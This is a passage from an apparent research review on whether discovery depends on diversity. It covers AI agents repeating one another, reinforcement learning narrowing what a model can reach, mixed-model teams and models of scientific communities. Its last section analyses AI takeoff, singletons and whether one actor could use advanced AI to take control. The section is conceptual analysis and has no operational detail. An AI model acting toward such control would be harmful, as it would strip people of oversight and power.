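Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the original study's best-known example, in which metaphors for time seemed to form two groups, rivers and weavers. In the original data, 90% of the responses used a river, only about 3% used weaving, and the rest used many other images. This is strong evidence of repetition, but "time" was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. The evidence shows that models repeat one another on open questions, but not that they do so more than people would, because neither study has a usable human comparison and people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

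### Does training narrow what a model can reach?

Developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This training usually improves a single attempt, but it might reduce the variety across a thousand attempts.

Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose an untrained model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the expected share solved rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 1,000 attempts at each, the untrained model almost certainly solves both, while the trained one solves only A.

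*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that, across several model families and sizes, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when given few attempts. With many attempts, the original models could solve problems that the trained ones couldn't. The study concludes that the trained models' successful reasoning was already available in the originals. However, a model given hundreds of attempts may reach a correct numerical answer through bad reasoning, so success over many attempts (pass@k) can overstate the original model's reasoning ability.

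*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains the narrowing by noting that training has no success to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails, so the model learns nothing from the hardest problems. The paper argues that a curriculum, which orders training so that the model can build up to harder problems, can extend the range of problems it can solve. POET similarly created obstacle courses just beyond what its current robots could do. The narrowing therefore seems to be a weakness of the standard method, not a necessary result of training towards a goal.

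With a large team of agents and a good checker, a developer might do better by mixing copies of the most accurate model with copies of an earlier version that makes more mistakes but tries a wider range of approaches. The pass@k results suggest that this might work, but they come from short problems and may not hold for research that takes days.

### Do varied ideas lead to better research?

In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 11,000 attempts at machine-learning competitions by agents based on six models. Each agent began by proposing up to five solutions, and the researchers measured how evenly these were spread over different types of machine-learning model. Agents with more varied proposals tended to win more medals (correlation 0.57).

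That correlation could simply mean that more capable models also propose more varied ideas. The three best models proposed an average of 3.5 different types among their first five ideas, compared with 2.8 for the three weakest. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with one model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 competitions with ten runs each. With each of two search methods, they compared instructions that encouraged varied ideas with instructions that asked for similar ones.

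| Search method | Varied ideas, attempts winning a medal | Similar ideas, attempts winning a medal |
|---|---|---|
| Always improve the best solution | 45.5% | 38.6% |
| Tree search that also explores others | 47.0% | 38.6% |

This is good evidence that varied starting ideas can help, even when they all come from one model. But Audran-Reiss and colleagues estimate that about half of the drop came from two competitions. In these, the agents told to propose similar ideas kept trying a model called T5, which they couldn't get to work in time. The agents with varied ideas sometimes made the same mistake, but they also had other plans. Variety therefore helped partly by giving agents something else to try when they couldn't carry out a plan, which may matter less as they get better at programming. The agents told to propose similar ideas also weren't given the instruction to progress from simple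 solutions to complex ones, so the experiment changed more than variety.

Results from another benchmark are less consistent. *FML-bench* (2025) found that, among agents using the same language model, those that explored more widely tended to do better. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six agents on 18 research tasks and found no association between the diversity of solutions and performance. Agents did better if they settled on a direction early and explored within it. Sakarvadia and colleagues similarly found that in code search, concentrating on a good approach worked better than adding as much variety as possible.

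### When copies see one another's choices

The blind-spot calculation treats the copies' attempts as independent, apart from their shared blind spot. That assumption fails if the agents imitate one another. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues on how easily this happens. Each agent began with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, and their instructions didn't mention agreement.

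Most of the ten models tested tended to follow the majority, so a small early majority could grow until all the agents agreed. More capable models could generally reach agreement in larger groups. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and roughly 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest size tested.

The experiment shows that copies can lose their initial variety without being told to. It doesn't show that agents would abandon a good proof because a thousand others disagreed, since no option was correct and agents lost nothing by following others. The 936 AI scientists, who converged on an early leader after seeing one another's scores, are a more realistic example.

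Agents can also lose variety when they develop research ideas together. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) had teams of agents write research proposals and found that the ideas became less varied when some agents had authority over others. Stronger models wrote better individual proposals, but each new one added less variety. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025), however, found that more agents, longer discussions and more varied roles all broadened the ideas. Both results can be true, because agents with different roles can introduce new ideas and a dominant leader can suppress them. A simple precaution is to have agents write down their first ideas before seeing anyone else's.

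### Putting variety back

The easiest way to get more variety is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new ways of asking for a metaphor. The most effective was to tell the model it was a poet known for startling images. By one measure, the spread of the responses almost tripled. The most common idea also fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that could be classified. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. Much of the added variety may have been in wording.

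Telling a model to be bold can make its ideas less diverse. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, an agent that repeatedly revised its ideas to make them bolder produced a much narrower set, with a diversity score of 0.575. The score was 0.739 when a person chose the problem and the AI proposed the solution. Varied personas and constraints also helped, but people working without AI still produced the most diverse ideas. A person's choice of problem seems to give the model a new starting point, whereas repeated revision pulls different ideas towards the same notion of boldness.

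Training can also broaden a model's ideas. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to explore when proposing research. A measure of how fully its proposals covered seven kinds of research rose from 0.738 to 0.943. Part of the gain came from occasionally replacing the model's chosen action with a less familiar one during training. However, a wider range of proposals may not lead to more discoveries.

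The more direct remedy is to use different models. Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) tested this in *DEI* ("Diversity in Evolutionary Inference") using Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. They ran a version of MAP-Elites that sorted programs into a grid by how much memory they touched and by their length multiplied by their survival time.

One experiment compared one model working alone, four copies of one model, and a mixed team of GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The model working alone made 250 calls per round, and each member of a team of four made 62, so the totals were almost the same. After each round, every member sent its best program to the others. These programs became new opponents and could also fill empty cells in the other members' grids. This resembles the islands used in code evolution, except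 that each island in the mixed team had a different model.

| Measure | One model alone | Four copies | Four different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of grid cells filled | 63.0% | 59.0% | 80.6% |
| Total quality across the grid | 20.46 | 29.85 | 45.90 |

Four copies filled slightly fewer cells than one model working alone, so dividing the work did not by itself widen the search. In the mixed team, 42 to 48% of the programs that members received filled a previously empty cell, compared with 9 to 35% among copies. We would expect this if each model can find programs that the others rarely write.

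This is the clearest evidence here that agent diversity can help on a fixed budget, but the differences in how well the best programs fought were often no larger than the variation between runs. The paper is also inconsistent about total quality, since identical copies stayed ahead until the final round according to the caption of one chart. The figures for the combined grids don't show whether four copies of the strongest model would have matched the mixed team. Core War rewards having many different strategies, so mixing models may help less on a problem with one good approach.

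### Several voices in one model

Varied perspectives might not require separate agents. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for them inside a single model's reasoning. They collected solutions to 8,262 problems from two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from several ordinary models. Evans and colleagues use this research on the "society of thought" to argue that intelligence is social.

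Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each solution and counted instances of four behaviors: asking and answering questions, changing perspective, disagreeing, and reconciling different views. It also estimated the number of distinct voices in each solution and each voice's personality and expertise. To check this method, the researchers gave it transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true number. It assigned 82% of the text to the right speaker when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

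With reasoning of similar length, DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than the related ordinary model to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to change perspective. Gemini identified five voices in the reasoning on one chemistry problem, including a skeptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions. But a method that can count the speakers in a real debate may also mistake ordinary self-correction for a second speaker. Someone who writes "wait, that can't be right" while doing arithmetic isn't necessarily taking another point of view.

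The researchers therefore tested whether changing this behavior would change the results. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features. One feature was active when people expressed surprise in conversation, for example by saying "Oh!". They strengthened it in a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 while the model solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the goal is to make 32 using 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Reversing the feature lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

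The steered model disagreed with itself and changed perspective more often, but it also checked its answers much more. This feature's effect was unusually large. Strengthening a random conversational feature improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. The experiment shows that this feature affects reasoning, but the benefit could come mainly from checking answers rather than from diverse perspectives.

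A training experiment by Kim and colleagues provides some further support. They rewarded a small model only for correct answers in the right format, and it began to question and disagree with itself more as its accuracy rose to about 58%. They also trained other copies on example solutions before this reinforcement learning. Some copies saw conversations between several characters, while others saw a single voice, with the same problems and correct answers. After 40 steps, the copies trained on conversations solved about 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for those trained on a single voice. With a different model, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. A conversational style therefore helped these models learn, although in the main experiment the model that started without example solutions eventually caught up.

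These results support the idea that considering different approaches and challenging them improves reasoning, and one model was enough for that. But every voice used the same weights, so none could have supplied knowledge the model lacked. The puzzles didn't test this limit because they needed only arithmetic the model already knew. A harder test would use problems that require knowledge the model lacks, and compare adding more internal voices with adding a second model.

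## What do human research communities show about independent goals?

All the voices inside one model work on the question somebody gave it. A developer or an experimenter also chose the task for almost every system described so far. Human researchers choose many of their own questions, and they compete for jobs, prizes and credit. Discovery may depend on that independence, or it may only need someone to spread the work over enough approaches. Philosophers and social scientists have studied this mostly with simple models of scientific communities, but also with some experiments and large studies of published papers.

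### A planner or a prize

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines a "philosopher-monarch" who can tell every scientist what to work on. In the 1780s, chemists were choosing between the phlogiston theory, which said that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and Lavoisier's new chemistry. Suppose the evidence favored one theory by 51% to 49%. If every chemist chose the favored theory, nobody would develop the other, although it was almost as likely to be true. A monarch who wanted the community to find the truth would keep some chemists on the weaker theory.

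Suppose ten researchers can choose between two methods for solving a problem. With n researchers, method A succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − 0.5ⁿ) and method B with probability 0.4(1 − 0.5ⁿ). Each extra researcher raises a method's chance of success by less than the one before. The methods succeed or fail independently, and each method that succeeds earns one unit of credit, which its users share equally.

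| Researchers on A and B | Chance that at least one method succeeds | Expected credit for each user of A | Expected credit for each user of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.799 | 0.080 | none |
| 8 and 2 | 0.858 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.866 | 0.113 | 0.117 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.867 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.862 | 0.155 | 0.078 |

A planner who knows these functions would put six researchers on A and four on B. Selfish researchers would not keep to that split, because someone on B expects 0.094 units and could get 0.113 by becoming the seventh researcher on A. With seven on A and three on B, nobody gains by switching. Competition for credit therefore does almost as well as the best plan, although no researcher is trying to help the community.

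Kitcher reached a similar conclusion under the different assumption that the two methods can't both succeed. Suppose method i succeeds with probability pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn)) when n researchers work on it, and method 1 has the better prospects. A community of N researchers should then split between the methods whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN. This favors splitting if the community is large, if a few researchers can bring a method close to its maximum chance of success (a large k), or if the methods are about equally promising.

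Selfishness works less well when a method needs several people to have much chance of success. One person who leaves method A for method B then gains nothing, so a large community can get stuck with everyone on A. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can solve this by moving their whole group to B at once, so "a certain amount of local autocracy" can make a community more flexible.

The way science assigns credit also affects how researchers divide their efforts. Science usually gives most of the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, even if a rival was very close. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) explains this rule as a way to divide resources among research programs so that society benefits as much as possible. Suppose only the first successful method earns credit in the example above, and each is equally likely to be first if both succeed. Self-interested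 researchers then split eight and two, with a success rate of 0.858. That is slightly worse than when credit is shared for every success, but much better than when everyone works on A.

Rewarding scientists for being first can also have bad effects. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that it discourages them from repeating earlier work, so the case for rewarding priority depends on assuming that published findings are reliable. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2020) argues that it can put some scientists at a disadvantage because of how news of a discovery spreads.

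Both the planner and the selfish researchers need to know the success functions to find these splits exactly. Kitcher accepts that this is an idealization, and says that real scientists have a rough sense of when too many people are using a method. A rough sense is enough in this example, because every split from five and five to eight and two has a success rate of at least 0.858. Even if each researcher chose at random, with an independent 30% chance of picking B, the average success rate would be 0.857. This spread could come from researchers' independent opinions or from a planner who assigns methods at random with the same odds.

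A planner can make a serious mistake by wrongly deciding that B is hopeless and assigning nobody to it. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move continents. A planner who trusted them might have ended work on continental drift, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the idea. Independent researchers can protect a community from a planner's confident error, and this is a better argument for them than the equilibrium at seven and three. A planner could also set aside some money for ideas it thinks are wrong, but it would have to choose among a great many of them.

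Kitcher's example assumes that everyone is trying to solve the same problem and independently chooses only their method, so none of this shows that researchers need different goals. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) adds that institutions inside and outside science, as well as individual self-interest, influence how real communities divide the work.

### Different methods for one goal

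In Kitcher's model, all researchers choose a method in the same way. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulate groups whose members search differently. The model places 2,000 points on a circle and gives each a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent has three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checks the points that many places ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps leads to one. The agents in a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until none of them can find a higher value.

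Hong and Page compared the ten agents that did best alone with ten chosen at random. When step lengths could be up to 12, the best agents averaged 92.56 as a group and the random ones 94.53. With lengths up to 20, the scores were 93.52 and 96.08. The best agents tended to have similar step lengths and so got stuck in the same places. Choosing agents at random also sacrificed little individual ability, since in one typical run the best of all 1,320 agents scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3.

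They also proved a theorem, which Hong and Page summarize as "diversity trumps ability". It assumes a finite set of types of agent, and that:

- no agent ever ends at a worse solution than it started from, and running it again from where it stopped changes nothing;
- no agent finds the best solution from every starting point;
- for every solution except the best, at least one agent will move on from it;
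- one agent is better on average than all the others.

The theorem applies to agents drawn at random, where every type of agent has some chance of appearing in each draw. With probability 1, there are numbers N₁ and a larger N such that N₁ randomly drawn agents do better together than the best N₁ of N randomly drawn agents.

In the proof, a large enough random group will contain every type of agent, so some agent can improve on any solution except the best. If N is much larger still, the best N₁ agents are all copies of the single best one, so they get stuck in the same places.

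Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argues that this makes the theorem trivial. Her example has six types of agent, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six types. If the die is rolled 10,000 times and only the best 50 agents are kept, they will almost certainly all be the same type. It isn't surprising that all six types together do better than 50 copies of one. The result doesn't help an employer who wants to hire 50 people from six applicants, because an employer can't hire copies of the same person.

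She also found an error. An agent that moves between two equally good solutions satisfies the third condition without improving anything, so the theorem needs the further assumption that no two solutions have the same value. According to Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Page's reply showed that this gap is easy to fix, and Daniel Kuehn's reply showed that the other criticisms do little damage to how political theorists use the result.

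The criticism about hiring seems right, but it applies less to AI, since a developer can run 50 copies of one model. The theorem still assumes that those copies together do no better than a single one. Copies of a language model don't meet this condition exactly because they make different random attempts, although their shared blind spots can limit how much the extra copies help.

Thompson also questions whether diversity explains the simulation's result. Groups she built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than a typical random group, which suggests that the benefit came from randomness. But that measure compares the order of the step lengths as well as the lengths themselves, so it can count two agents with the same three steps as completely different. Grim and colleagues instead built groups that together had as many different step lengths as possible.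 These groups clearly beat the random ones, which is good evidence that variety of method helps in this model.

Grim and colleagues also found that the result depends on the kind of problem. On the original landscapes, whose values were random, random groups beat groups of the best individuals in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. But an agent that did well on one landscape did no better than others on the next, so the "best" agents were just the luckiest. Grim and colleagues then smoothed the landscapes by setting random values only at some points and drawing straight lines between them. Once the random points were more than about four places apart on average, groups of the best individuals usually won, though by small margins. Agents that did well on one smoothed landscape also tended to do well on others, which is closer to what people mean by expertise. When the agents could choose from a wider range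 of step lengths, random groups did better again.

So variety of method can matter more than individual ability, but the model doesn't show how often this happens in real research. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reaches a similar conclusion after reproducing Hong and Page's simulations. All of Hong and Page's agents agree about which solutions are better, so an organization with one goal could assemble the whole group if it knew how to find people who search differently.

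### Mavericks and followers

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, modeled a research topic as a landscape with two hills. Each point is an approach to the topic, and its height is the importance of what a scientist would learn by using it. Some simulated scientists, called *followers*, preferred approaches that others had already tried, while *mavericks* avoided those approaches and *controls* ignored what others had done. Weisberg and Muldoon reported that mavericks did far better than the other two groups, and that adding some mavericks to a community of followers made the followers more productive.

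The second result came largely from programming errors, which weakens it as an argument for mixing different kinds of researcher. *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) examined the original code. The written rule let followers move to an explored point only if it was better than their current one, but the program also let them move to one that was equally good. On flat ground, a follower would take one step and then return to the point it had just left, so most followers spent the whole simulation moving between two points. Another error made the controls stand still 98% of the time on flat ground. Ten controls took an average of 6,075 steps to find both peaks in the runs where they succeeded, compared with 249 for ten scientists who wandered at random until they reached a hill.

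Alexander and colleagues corrected the followers' rule and repeated the test. A community of 100 followers explored 23% of the important points. After the researchers added 50 mavericks, the followers' own share fell slightly to 21%. The mixed community explored more in total, but only because of the mavericks' own exploration.

This correction removes one argument for mixing the two kinds of scientist, but it doesn't show that mixing never helps. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, found that combining explorers and followers helped under some conditions in a different landscape model. Alexander and colleagues also found that learning from others helped on more rugged landscapes, but only in some circumstances. They doubt that scientists could know in advance which kind of landscape they were on.

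### When less communication helps

Several models suggest that a community can do better if its members share less. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled scientists who choose between methods, try the one they currently think is better, and share their results with some of the others. If everyone sees every result, a run of misleading results can lead the whole community to abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

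Suppose a new treatment works 60% of the time and the old one 50%, but doctors don't know the new treatment's rate and will abandon it if it works in fewer than half of their trials. If they pool 20 trials, there is about a 13% chance that they all abandon it. If two separate groups run ten trials each, each group has a 17% chance of abandoning it, but the chance that both do is under 3%. But in about 28% of cases, only one group returns to the worse treatment, until the other persuades it to reconsider. Limiting communication therefore makes the community slower to agree but less likely to agree on the wrong answer.

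Michelini and Osorio (2025) note in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* that later work found this effect only when the problem is especially hard, such as when two methods are very similar in quality. An organization that needs a good answer soon may also prefer the faster, well-connected community.

David Lazer and Allan Friedman found a similar trade-off in a 2007 simulation in which people either copied a more successful contact or tried a small change of their own. Well-connected groups improved quickly but often settled on a mediocre solution, while sparsely connected groups improved more slowly but did better in the end. Michelini and Osorio reproduced this with 30 simulated scientists. In their model, an approach consists of ten yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depends on five others. When everyone could see everyone else's current approach,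 the community soon settled on one or two approaches. When the scientists were arranged in a ring and saw only their neighbors, they explored longer and usually ended with better approaches.

People can avoid this problem while still talking to each other. *Better than best* (Wu, 2024) simulated groups whose members copied a randomly chosen solution that was better than their own, instead of always copying the best one. These groups could end up with better solutions, presumably because their members didn't all adopt the same solution at once.

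In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd tested how connections between people affect the solutions their group finds. Groups of the same size worked on a computer task in which they could build new solutions from earlier ones. In fully connected groups, people copied the most successful members, and the solutions became much less varied. Partly connected groups kept more variety and combined it into complex solutions that the fully connected groups never found. This is stronger evidence than a simulation because real people decided whom to copy. But the task rewarded combining separate lines of work, and the experiment can't show how common such tasks are in research.

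All these results are about limited communication. The members of each group wanted the same thing, and the experimenter or programmer decided who could see whose work. One company could impose the same separation on its own teams, much as a code-evolution system keeps its islands apart. The results support keeping some groups separate, but they don't show that the groups need to be independent.

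### When researchers want different things

Michelini and Osorio also modeled scientists who disagree about what makes an approach good. Of these models, this one comes closest to representing independent goals. For example, one climate scientist may want to predict the Earth's average temperature, and another may want to simulate rainfall in one region. They can learn from each other's climate models but will judge them differently.

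Each part of an approach had probability d of having a controversial value. If it did, the scientists divided into groups that scored that part differently. A community succeeded to the extent that its members were satisfied with their approaches by their own standards.

When scientists had different standards, sharing had the opposite effect. Limited communication made the results worse, because an idea that one scientist rejected might be just what another needed, but it never reached the second scientist if the person between them also had no use for it. The most successful of these communities shared every idea they had tried, including the rejected ones, with everyone. With d at about 0.3 or above, they did better than the best communities whose members all agreed. The advantage depended on how many different views were available. At d = 0.3, a community with at most two views on each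 controversial point did worse than one with shared standards, while a community with up to ten did better.

This somewhat supports the idea that different goals help discovery, because people with different goals explore different approaches and can use one another's failures. But the model measures success separately for each scientist. It doesn't show that a community with many goals would be better at reaching any one of them. Michelini and Osorio also assume that sharing takes no time or effort and that scientists can immediately judge an approach developed for another purpose. In practice, reading everyone's failed attempts would take a lot of time.

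Photosynthesis research shows how this can work without such assumptions. The chemist Justus von Liebig proposed a model in 1843 because he wanted to improve crops. Adolf Baeyer proposed another in 1870 to explain the role of formaldehyde. Neither was trying to explain photosynthesis completely. Michelini and Osorio, drawing on the historian Kärin Nickelsen, describe how later scientists adapted parts of earlier models for their own purposes. The field reached an accurate model by about 1960.

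It is less clear that this required independent people. A planner could have paid one chemist to study crops and another to study formaldehyde, just as POET's single program gave its robots many different goals. But the planner would have had to know in advance that these questions were worth asking. POET could generate new obstacle courses because its designers had specified what an obstacle course was, but nobody in 1843 had a list of the questions that would matter for photosynthesis. Independent researchers don't need such a list, because each only has to find a question that seems worthwhile for their own reasons. That is a plausible advantage, but we can't tell from the history of one successful field how large it is, or how many independent projects led nowhere.

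### Small teams and scientists who use AI

Studies of published research cover far more cases, although they can't control what scientists choose to do. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They measured whether later work replaced a paper's sources or continued to build on them. Let a be the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its sources, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only its sources. The disruption score is

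(a − b)/(a + b + c).

If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both it and its sources, and two cite only the sources, the score is 0.4. A score near 1 means the new paper has largely replaced its sources, and a negative score means most papers that cite it also cite its sources.

Smaller teams tended to have higher scores, while larger teams tended to develop recent and popular ideas. Most of the difference appeared even when the same people moved between teams of different sizes, so a preference for small teams among more original scientists doesn't fully explain it. But the same person may join a small team for a risky idea and a large one for a project that needs expensive equipment, so team size may not have caused the difference.

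This is some reason to keep many small teams, especially since large teams of AI agents may not be good at both kinds of work. But it is weak evidence about independent goals, because a small team may work on a question its funder chose, and one large organization could run many small teams.

Independent researchers' work can also become less varied without anyone directing them. Evans, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and Yong Li studied 41.3 million natural science papers for *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026). Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% drop in the range of topics studied and a 22% drop in how much scientists engaged with one another's work. Research that used AI tended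 to move towards areas with plenty of data.

The study is good evidence that having many independent actors doesn't guarantee variety. The scientists were largely free to choose different topics, yet those using AI covered a narrower range. The reduction was modest, at less than 5%, and ambitious scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, which could explain part of their success. Most of the papers also predate the research agents of 2026, which could make the narrowing worse by repeating the ideas that models share, or reduce it by making neglected topics easier to study.

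The ten-researcher example suggests how this can happen. Self-interest spread the researchers out because users of the same method had to share the credit, so each received less when a method was crowded. If everyone who used a successful method received a full unit of credit instead, all ten would choose A, and the chance of success would fall to 0.799, the same as under a planner who ignored B.

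## Does a need for diversity favor one dominant actor or many?

The number of actors doesn't determine how much variety they produce, since independent scientists can all choose the same method and a sensible planner can spread people over several. This also applies to the companies and governments that develop AI, but more is at stake there than the rate of discovery, because one of them might use advanced AI to overtake the others and take control. If discovery depends on having many independent actors, such a takeover would seem less likely, because a frontrunner working alone would run short of new ideas.

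### Takeoff and the singleton

*Takeoff* is the transition from AI that is about as capable as people to superintelligence, which is far more capable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts "minutes, hours, or days". In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider such a fast takeoff very unlikely, because developers have limited computing power and need about three months to train a leading model. They still think AI could improve enormously within months.

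Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers include:

- preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy;
- exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

A singleton could be a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten, a world dictatorship, or a democratic world republic. It could also form without a central government if all advanced cultures came to share the same values or a self-enforcing moral code. Bostrom adds that a singleton could contain a huge variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several actors with advanced AI hold power and none controls the rest.

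The likelier outcome isn't necessarily the better one. Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, but says it could be good, bad or neutral. If discovery needs many independent actors, a singleton might be less likely to form. Or one might form anyway and discover less, which would give people a reason to avoid a singleton but wouldn't mean they will.

### The argument for many actors

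The argument that diversity will stop any one actor from pulling away has three premises:

1. Discovery at the frontier needs diversity.
2. No single controller can maintain the kind of diversity that discovery needs.
3. An actor without that diversity falls behind the others.

Evans and colleagues think the way to more powerful AI is "composing richer social systems" rather than building one enormous AI. They expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. They warn that expecting a single dominant mind leads to policies against a technology that may never exist.

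In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) similarly suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do any task people routinely do, may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. In *Agent networks*, Neely (2026) quotes the essay's claim that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude", because it temporarily combines models, memories and tools.

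*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives an economic reason to expect many agents. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialized ones and combine them. To write a financial report, one agent might search for company filings, another might extract the figures, and a third might run code to find trends. Together they can do something none of them could do alone. Tomašev and colleagues think general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of this kind, possibly without anyone noticing right away.

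None of these three works rules out a single company owning the whole society of agents. Tomašev and colleagues even mention that the agents may be copies of one model, which would make them easier to coordinate.

The economist Robin Hanson came closer to the full argument in a 2008 debate with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson argued that most progress comes from many small improvements across the economy, and that firms get most of their tools and knowledge from others. A project that tried to develop everything itself would therefore fall behind those that traded and shared. He pointed out that earlier jumps in growth, such as the industrial revolution, didn't let one small group outgrow the rest of the world. His argument requires independent actors, because they hold the knowledge that a lone project would lack.

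### Does power require open-ended discovery?

In the experiments with search algorithms and AI agents, variety helped on some problems, especially when several approaches remained plausible, but the results do not show a general need for diversity. The variety was mostly among candidate solutions, and one controller usually managed it.

An actor also doesn't have to discover everything to become dominant. It may need only better AI, faster chips or stronger weapons, and people can measure progress on many of these. A developer can quickly see whether a new training method gives a better model for the same computing power. In code evolution, where progress is also easy to measure, simple searches often did as well as elaborate ones.

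*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists four routes to superintelligence: larger models with more data, new technological paradigms, better coordination between agents, and AI that improves itself. Diversity is most plausibly needed for new paradigms, because researchers may not recognize the early steps as progress. For much of the 1990s and 2000s, most AI researchers neglected neural networks, and the field owes a good deal to the few groups that kept working on them. But a company that can reach superintelligence by enlarging its current models may not need another new paradigm.

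### Can one controller keep enough variety?

A single company can already run thousands of agents that try different things, as OpenAI did on the Navier–Stokes problem. It can also combine different models, which widened the search in the Core War experiment. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton could use evolutionary algorithms to make itself more diverse if that served its goals. He warns against assuming that every singleton would be as rigid and unimaginative as a large human bureaucracy.

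The argument also has a logical gap. Even if discovery needs independent actors, a democratic world republic could contain millions of them and still be a singleton, as long as it had the final say on matters such as war. The need for independent actors would therefore count against a world with one mind or one employer, but not against every world with one highest authority.

Still, a controller that could maintain variety may choose not to. It may stop work that threatens its plans or that it wrongly considers hopeless, as a planner might have done with research on continental drift.

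A controller also has reason to fear agents whose goals differ from its own. Tomašev and colleagues note that using copies of one model can reduce differences in goals within a group. If independent goals help discovery, the controller has to choose between more discovery and more security. An actor trying to become a singleton can't easily ignore security, since a singleton, by Bostrom's definition, must be able to prevent internal threats.

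This conflict may be milder than it sounds, because agents can use different methods while sharing a goal, as in Hong and Page's simulations. It is more serious if discovery depends on people asking questions that the controller wouldn't think worth asking.

Historians have made a similar argument about Europe, which had many competing states while China usually had one emperor. Jared Diamond gives the example of Columbus, who failed to persuade the king of Portugal to fund his voyage but eventually persuaded the rulers of Spain. In China, the Ming court ended its great ocean expeditions in the 1430s, and no rival Chinese state could continue them. Joel Mokyr adds that Europe benefited from having both many rulers and one community of scholars, because thinkers who got into trouble with one ruler could move to another country, and books and letters carried their ideas across borders.

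Critics of this argument have several replies:

- Europe had many states for about a thousand years before it pulled ahead, so division alone can't explain the timing.
- India also had many competing states for long periods, but it didn't industrialize first.
- China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) produced movable type and some of the earliest gunpowder weapons, though the Song also had powerful rivals to the north.
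- Kenneth Pomeranz attributes much of Britain's later lead to accessible coal and to land in the Americas.

The history therefore can't show that innovation needs competing states. It does make it plausible that they help by letting someone with a rejected idea try again elsewhere. A controller could imitate this by setting up several funders and promising not to overrule them, but it could later break the promise.

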